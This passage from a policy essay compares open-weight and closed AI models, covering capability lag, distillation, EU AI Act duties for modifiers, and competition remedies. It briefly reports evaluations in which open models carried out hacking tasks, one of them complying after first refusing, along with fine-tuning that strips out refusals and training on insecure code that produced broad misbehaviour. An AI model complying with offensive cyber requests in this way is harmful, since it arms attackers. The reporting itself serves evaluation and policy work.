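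The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it scored about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, so some of the lag is the model's age.

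In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

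Other estimates range from four months to ten:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026.
- Mozilla measured the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, and their limit doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag was 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.
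- *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones.

The last result suggests that some estimates are too low. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the test questions, but neither improves the model's performance on a hospital's own letters.

Timing accounts for some of the difference between Raschka's three-month gap and Epoch's gap of six to seven months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch published its cybersecurity result. The subject tested probably matters more. Open-weight models also trailed by more than three months in AISI's tests, and by more on long jobs than on short ones. A deployer should therefore measure the gap on its own task, since it may be zero for some tasks, such as extracting dates.

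### Models that developers hold back

All these estimates measure from the date a closed model becomes available to the public, though its developer may already have had it for some time, as Raschka acknowledges. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

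The 177-day lag for Amazon's Ergo starts from that June release. If Mythos Preview had reached the same score in April, the lag would be 240 days. The Preview may have been somewhat weaker, since Anthropic reports gains between it and the June version. But Anthropic must have had the Preview for a while before announcing it, so the lag could also be longer.

A deployer choosing between models can ignore the months when a model exists but isn't for sale. But those months matter for judging who can produce the most capable models and who can use them first in their own research.

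### How capability travels

Downloadable weights transfer the most capability, because the recipient gets everything the model can do and can change it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, counted 151,448 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. Between 180 and 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of the year, making up at least a quarter of the total.

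That is good evidence that many people can modify Qwen, but a count of derivatives doesn't show how many are useful. Many are quantised copies, which store the same weights with less precision so that they fit on smaller machines. A student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a model that a hospital uses daily. The count also misses private models, and companies often keep a model private after training it on their own data. Estimates differ too. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Making a derivative also doesn't require the ability to pretrain a model like Qwen.

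**Distillation** can transfer part of a closed model's ability to a company that has only the model's answers, not its weights. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of using distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't show how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than Moonshot's own work.

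Sellers find distillation hard to stop because a question asked to collect training data looks much like any other. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to redirect some suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that a rival would learn only from the weaker model's answers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several American companies that have based products on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Kimi.

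Distillation makes the lag estimates harder to interpret. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities Chinese developers built with their own chips, data and staff from those they derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, returning staff and other routes. If much of the progress is derived, a three-month lag doesn't mean that Chinese developers would reach the same point alone in three months. The lag might shrink if American developers slowed down, but Chinese developers would also have less to copy. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much progress comes from each source.

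**Published methods** help other developers train their own models. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent now write most of the popular papers on Hugging Face's site, according to its report *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Popularity is only a rough sign of a method's value, since a company may publish its second-best method and keep the best one private.

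Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way that leading developers' efficiency improvements spread. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody counts the ideas a researcher brings to a new employer.

**Rented training services** let more organisations modify models. Bridgewater trained its document filter on Tinker, a hosted service, so it did not need its own cluster of processors. Several companies can offer to train a model with open weights, but the developer of a closed model can end the service, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning.

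### What doesn't come with the weights

A downloaded model contains none of the private knowledge that made the best specialised models valuable. Bridgewater's model began to do well only after its investors had corrected the training labels, and Thomson Reuters needed thousands of hours of lawyers' time. A competitor could download the same Qwen models today and still lack the investors' corrections and the lawyers' work. Cheaper computing doesn't remove this obstacle. Pilz and colleagues note that if one company holds much of the best data, efficiency gains help its rivals less, although better algorithms also reduce the amount of data a model needs.

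Skilled staff also remain scarce. A hosted service manages the processors, but someone still has to notice when a grader rewards false alarms or a learning rate is ten times too low.

The supply of base models also limits the spread of capability. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists ten releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine came from five Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. Deployers everywhere therefore depend on a few developers to keep giving away models that are expensive to build, and these developers may stop if they need more revenue or their government objects.

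Meta has shown how quickly a developer's policy can change. Its Llama models had been among the most widely used bases, but in April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark. Developers who had built on Llama could keep using it but did not get the successor they expected. Meta then partly reversed its decision, releasing Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and Muse Spark Open in October. The October model's licence limits commercial use, though many developers can use it free of charge. With the release of Amazon's Ergo in December, the American supply of open-weight models has recovered a good deal since the spring, but it could shrink again just as fast.

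### Wider benefit and wider misuse

Open-weight models serve people whom no large developer would find profitable. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. Businesses can also keep confidential data on their own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Open-weight models can also cost far less to use. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

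Attackers pay the same low price. AISI had little trouble getting open-weight models to attempt offensive tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied when asked again a few times. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

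Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a controlled test, Epoch AI examined what a capable attacker might do with GLM-5.3 during this gap. The model worked backwards from fixes to the Firefox browser and built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attack to succeed.

It is less clear how much harm has followed. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that some warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 has reached the hacking ability that caused alarm in April, yet there was little public evidence of a great change more than a month after its release. A criminal with a working attack also still has to lure people to the page. Lambert largely kept to this view at the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability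 reports, but admitted to being nervous about it.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show what would have happened if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been able to use Mythos for more than four months to find and fix flaws. A leak would have given attackers the same ability on the first day. Successful break-ins can also go unnoticed for months. The evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is consistent with AISI's view that the lag is useful mainly as time to prepare.

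### Dividing access to one model

A developer can offer different people different abilities from the same base model, as Anthropic did with its November 2026 release. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A bank's security team can therefore get help that Fable's safeguards would block for an anonymous customer, and Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model.

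This arrangement works because every request passes through computers that Anthropic controls or supervises. The company can check who is asking, screen the request, send it to a weaker model, look for patterns of abuse across many requests and close an account. If somebody finds a way around a safeguard, Anthropic can change it for all users at once. But one company then decides who counts as a legitimate researcher. A small laboratory that fails the vetting, or doesn't know about the programme, gets the restricted version even if it has good reasons for wanting full access.

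A developer can't divide access in this way after publishing the weights. A filter that runs beside the model is separate software, and whoever downloads the weights can leave it out. Training the model to refuse puts the safeguard into the weights, but further training can remove it, and even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens it. The developer can't block users or see what they ask. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

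A developer can still make choices before releasing an open model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and kept its stronger Muse Wonder model closed. Holding back the stronger model limits what everyone can download, but it doesn't let Meta give different users different access, since a hospital and a criminal who download Muse Spark Open get the same file.

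## Choosing rules for shared base models

When two organisations have shaped a model, a regulator has to decide which of them is responsible for what it does. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own letters, and the resulting model misses an urgent referral. The fault may lie in the base model, the hospital's training data or the way staff used the answers. Putting all the blame on the developer would discourage companies from publishing weights, but if the hospital took all of it, its staff would have to find flaws in a model whose training they never saw.

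Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, apply a principle from the economics of law that assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. One developer can fix a flaw in a base model more cheaply than a thousand deployers can, but only a deployer such as a hospital knows what counts as urgent in its own setting. Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the base model in general use and the deployer to test the adapted model where it will be used. If someone keeps a copy of the original base model, investigators can later check whether the developer's or the deployer's work caused a bad answer.

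### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, meaning the finished product that people use. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
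- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

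The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A new provider has to document only its changes and the data it added, but if the original carried systemic risk, it takes on the safety duties too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

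The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. It gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems but doesn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. With some exceptions, it also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems developed by the same group of companies as their underlying model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise another company's product built on the same OpenAI model.

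The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

High-risk uses such as recruitment have a separate rule that doesn't depend on compute. A company that uses a general product for such a purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this would include a personnel department that used ChatGPT to assess a few candidates. The think tank CERRE (2026) points out that a modifier's new duties can affect other companies in the chain, so the original developer may also have to help.

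### A LoRA run and Composer 2

The company with the contract assistant is nowhere near the one-third line. Its 3,000 marked clauses come to 4.5 million training tokens over three passes. Suppose that it uses LoRA, which needs about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, on a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure). The added share is

(⅔ × 4.5 million) / 15 trillion = 0.00002%.

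The company could repeat the run more than a million times without becoming a provider of the model. If it used the same method to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules could still apply.

Composer 2 far exceeds the one-third threshold. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from its base, Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor added about three times the base's compute, or about nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, but Cursor's compute would still exceed a third of the base's.

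Cursor would have a hard time arguing that Composer is too narrow to be a general-purpose model. Composer mainly writes code, but it also follows instructions in English and plans long jobs. The guidelines leave out models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Hacker and Holweg criticise an early Commission suggestion that coding models are narrow, because code controls everything from trading systems to medical devices.

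Cursor might even have safety duties that Moonshot, which made the base model, does not have. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. Kimi uses 32 billion weights per token, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 52 trillion tokens. Composer 2 used four times as much compute as Kimi, including Kimi's own training, so it would reach 10²⁵ if Kimi had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. This assumes that the Commission counts both companies' training, as the Act's reference to the "cumulative" amount suggests.

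Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and the connection became known only after outsiders examined the model. Moonshot then said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). The documentation required by the Act goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on a model, so ordinary customers might still not learn which base model a product uses. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and modifications. Such a database could also help a regulator count the products that share a flaw.

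### Whether compute measures risk

A company can estimate its compute before training, and a regulator can check the figure against records. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

But compute is a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make GPT-4o behave badly on unrelated questions. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, makes the same objection and adds that deployers may struggle to estimate the original model's compute. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on hate speech. The original developer didn't make the change, and under a rule based only on compute, the company that did would probably have no duty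 to assess it.

The relative threshold has other odd effects. If a base model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a modifier could add 3.3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with less than a third of that amount would be presumed to carry systemic risk. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30%, without either crossing the threshold.

Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a structured check of whether the change creates or increases a risk. Their approach would cover the hate-speech chatbot, but a company couldn't be sure of its legal position before training. A compromise would be to keep the compute threshold for documentation and require anyone who sells or publishes a modified model to run the same safety tests before and after the change. Training that uses a lot of compute usually adds data and abilities worth documenting,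 and the tests would measure danger directly. Neither rule would stop someone who modifies a model in secret.

Companies are already unsure whether they count as model providers. Endal and colleagues describe a firm that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own name, using only prompts and retrieval. The firm decided that it was not a model provider but keeps technical records anyway. Hacker and Holweg, however, argue that a company that puts its own brand on a general-purpose model should count as the provider. The disagreement matters because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

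A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for injured people. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), and holds makers liable without proof of negligence. It treats software developers as manufacturers, along with anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control (Goodwin, *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*, 2025). Hacker and Holweg want "substantial" to mean the same in both laws. That would be simpler for companies, but the shared test would need to include risk, because a compute threshold alone could protect a developer who makes a small but harmful change.

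### When an exemption makes models more open

The EU exempts providers of open models from the documentation duties and from having to appoint an EU representative. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. Meta's Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify because its licence limits commercial use. Models with systemic risk don't qualify either, and exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data.

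Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study when such an exemption changes what developers do. A regulator announces an openness threshold θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty *p*, which represents the cost of the duties that open models escape. As in the game of Laufer and colleagues, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and the deployer raises performance from α₀ to α₁. But here the base model already exists, so the developer chooses only its openness ω. Revenue equals α₁. The developer earns

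[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω),

minus *p* if ω is below θ, and the deployer earns

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − *c*α₁ω.

Here ε is the value of a good reputation for openness and *c* is the running cost. Opening the model costs the developer licence income and the work of releasing it safely, but it makes improvement cheaper and moves running costs to the deployer. The deployer's best choice is

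α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω]/2.

The table applies these formulas with ε = 0.1, *c* = 0.01, equal revenue shares and a threshold of 0.2. "Closed" means an openness just above zero, before any penalty.

| Base performance | Developer's profit: closed, open | Deployer's profit: closed, open | Penalty needed to make the developer open the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.050, 0.078 | 0.003 |
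| 1 | 0.49, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.45, 1.08 | 2.50, 3.01 | 1.37 |

With the weakest base model, openness costs the developer little and helps the deployer a lot. If the developer's share then rises to 60%, both companies earn more than they did when the model was closed. With the strongest base model, the regulator needs a penalty worth more than half the developer's profit to enforce openness, and the two companies' combined profit falls from 4.95 to 4.09. Qiu and colleagues reach the same general conclusion that rules on openness can benefit both companies when base models are weak, but at most move money from the developer to the deployer when they are strong.

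A badly chosen rule can do harm without making any model more open. If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and keeps its model closed. If the regulator demands an openness of 0.5, the developer in the middle row would make a loss of 0.15 by complying, so no penalty could persuade it to comply. A penalty above 0.49 would drive it out of the market.

The EU's paperwork costs little compared with what a frontier developer earns from its API, so such a company is unlikely to publish its best weights just to get the exemption. The exemption matters more for weaker models, where openness should do the most good according to the theory. However, Qiu and colleagues reduce openness to a single number and leave out competing developers, and they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety.

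### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, a coalition of technology companies asked US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. Its letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison sees the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

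The letter's signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a single company would miss. They also point out that closed models can be stolen or fail unnoticed. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

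The economic argument fits the evidence on prices and adaptation. Many signatories would also profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents computers to people who run them.

The security argument relies on a comparison with open-source software that only partly holds. A programmer can find a fault by reading the code and then publish a fix, but reading a model's weights seldom reveals what is wrong.

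People who worry about misuse emphasise that the release of a model's weights can't be undone. Defenders may not need public weights if a developer gives vetted organisations access to a closed model, although the developer then decides which defenders get access.

A regulator could ask what a new release would add to the models that attackers can already download. If an equally capable Chinese model is available, a US ban on the new one would burden American companies and hardly slow attackers. If the new model would be the first with a dangerous ability, even a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix the worst flaws. These cases favor testing for specific abilities before release over a general ban on open weights. The tests could miss dangerous abilities, and developers in other countries might not run them.

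The letter also asks lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with the unlawful copying of closed models. That distinction would protect a company that trains a small model on outputs it is allowed to use. It would be harder to enforce against a rival that spreads its requests over thousands of accounts.

### Competition remedies

Rules on openness do little to help a deployer that needs a closed model. Competition authorities can act more directly. The table lists some steps that governments, authorities and courts had taken by the end of 2025.

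| Remedy | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Reviewed and cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team (2024); found that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger (2025) | Dropped its Inflection review after member states withdrew their requests (2024) | Federal Trade Commission staff reported on cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) |
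| Access on equal terms | Published principles on access and fair dealing (2023–2024) | Opened a case on Meta's limits on rival AI services in WhatsApp (2025) | A court barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app (2025) |
| Portability | An inquiry recommended considering special oversight of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses (2025) | The Data Act makes switching cloud provider easier and bans switching charges from January 2027 | Federal Trade Commission staff warned that cloud partnerships could make switching harder (2025) |
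| Public compute | Opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer (2025) | Started the AI Factories programme (2024) | Started a pilot of a national AI research resource (2024) |

**Merger control** is meant to stop a company from buying a business that its rivals depend on. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, a merger between a developer and a deployer hurts users when it cuts them off from better models and the deployer's experience with one model isn't worth much. SpaceX went on offering rival models after buying Cursor, which shows how hard this is to predict. Blocking such deals can also keep a company dependent on its competitors, when a sale may be its best way out. A rule limited to ordinary purchases could also miss deals with much the same result, as when Microsoft hired most of the startup Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company.

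**Access on equal terms** would stop a developer from favouring its own products over its customers' products. The problem arises in programming tools, where OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to companies that compete with Codex and Claude Code. But OpenAI and SpaceX settled their dispute without a regulator, and deployers can still choose among several strong models. The case for a duty to supply would be stronger if only one developer sold something customers could not do without. Such a duty could also force a developer to serve a customer that breaks its terms or copies its model, and it would conflict with programmes that limit dangerous abilities to vetted users. A narrower rule could require developers to give long notice and written reasons before cutting off a business customer, except for urgent safety problems.

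**Portability** rules would reduce the cost of switching to another developer. Labelling accounted for half of the $60,000 spent on the contract assistant, so a right to download labels, prompts, test results and logs would protect a large part of the investment. A right to take away a fine-tuned model would be worth less, because an adapter trained on a closed base is useless without that base. Requiring the developer to run old adapters for years would solve that problem but might lead it to stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is already doing. The Data Act was written with cloud services in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers fine-tuned weights. Requiring developers only to let customers export their own material in ordinary files would avoid most of these difficulties.

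**Public compute** is meant to lower the cost of entry, and the coalition asks in its letter for more of it for startups and researchers. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million and has 5,448 processors, roughly fifteen times as many as Thomson Reuters used at any one time for Thomson, although Isambard-AI's are of an older type. That is enough to train many specialised models and run independent safety tests, but far too little for a frontier model if a single training run now costs several billion dollars. Much of the money also goes to Nvidia, the most dominant firm in the supply chain. Subsidising the use of existing models is riskier, because Xu and colleagues show that a developer may respond by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. Governments could get more competition for their money by asking those who train models on public machines to publish the weights, data and code, provided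 that safety tests find no serious new danger.
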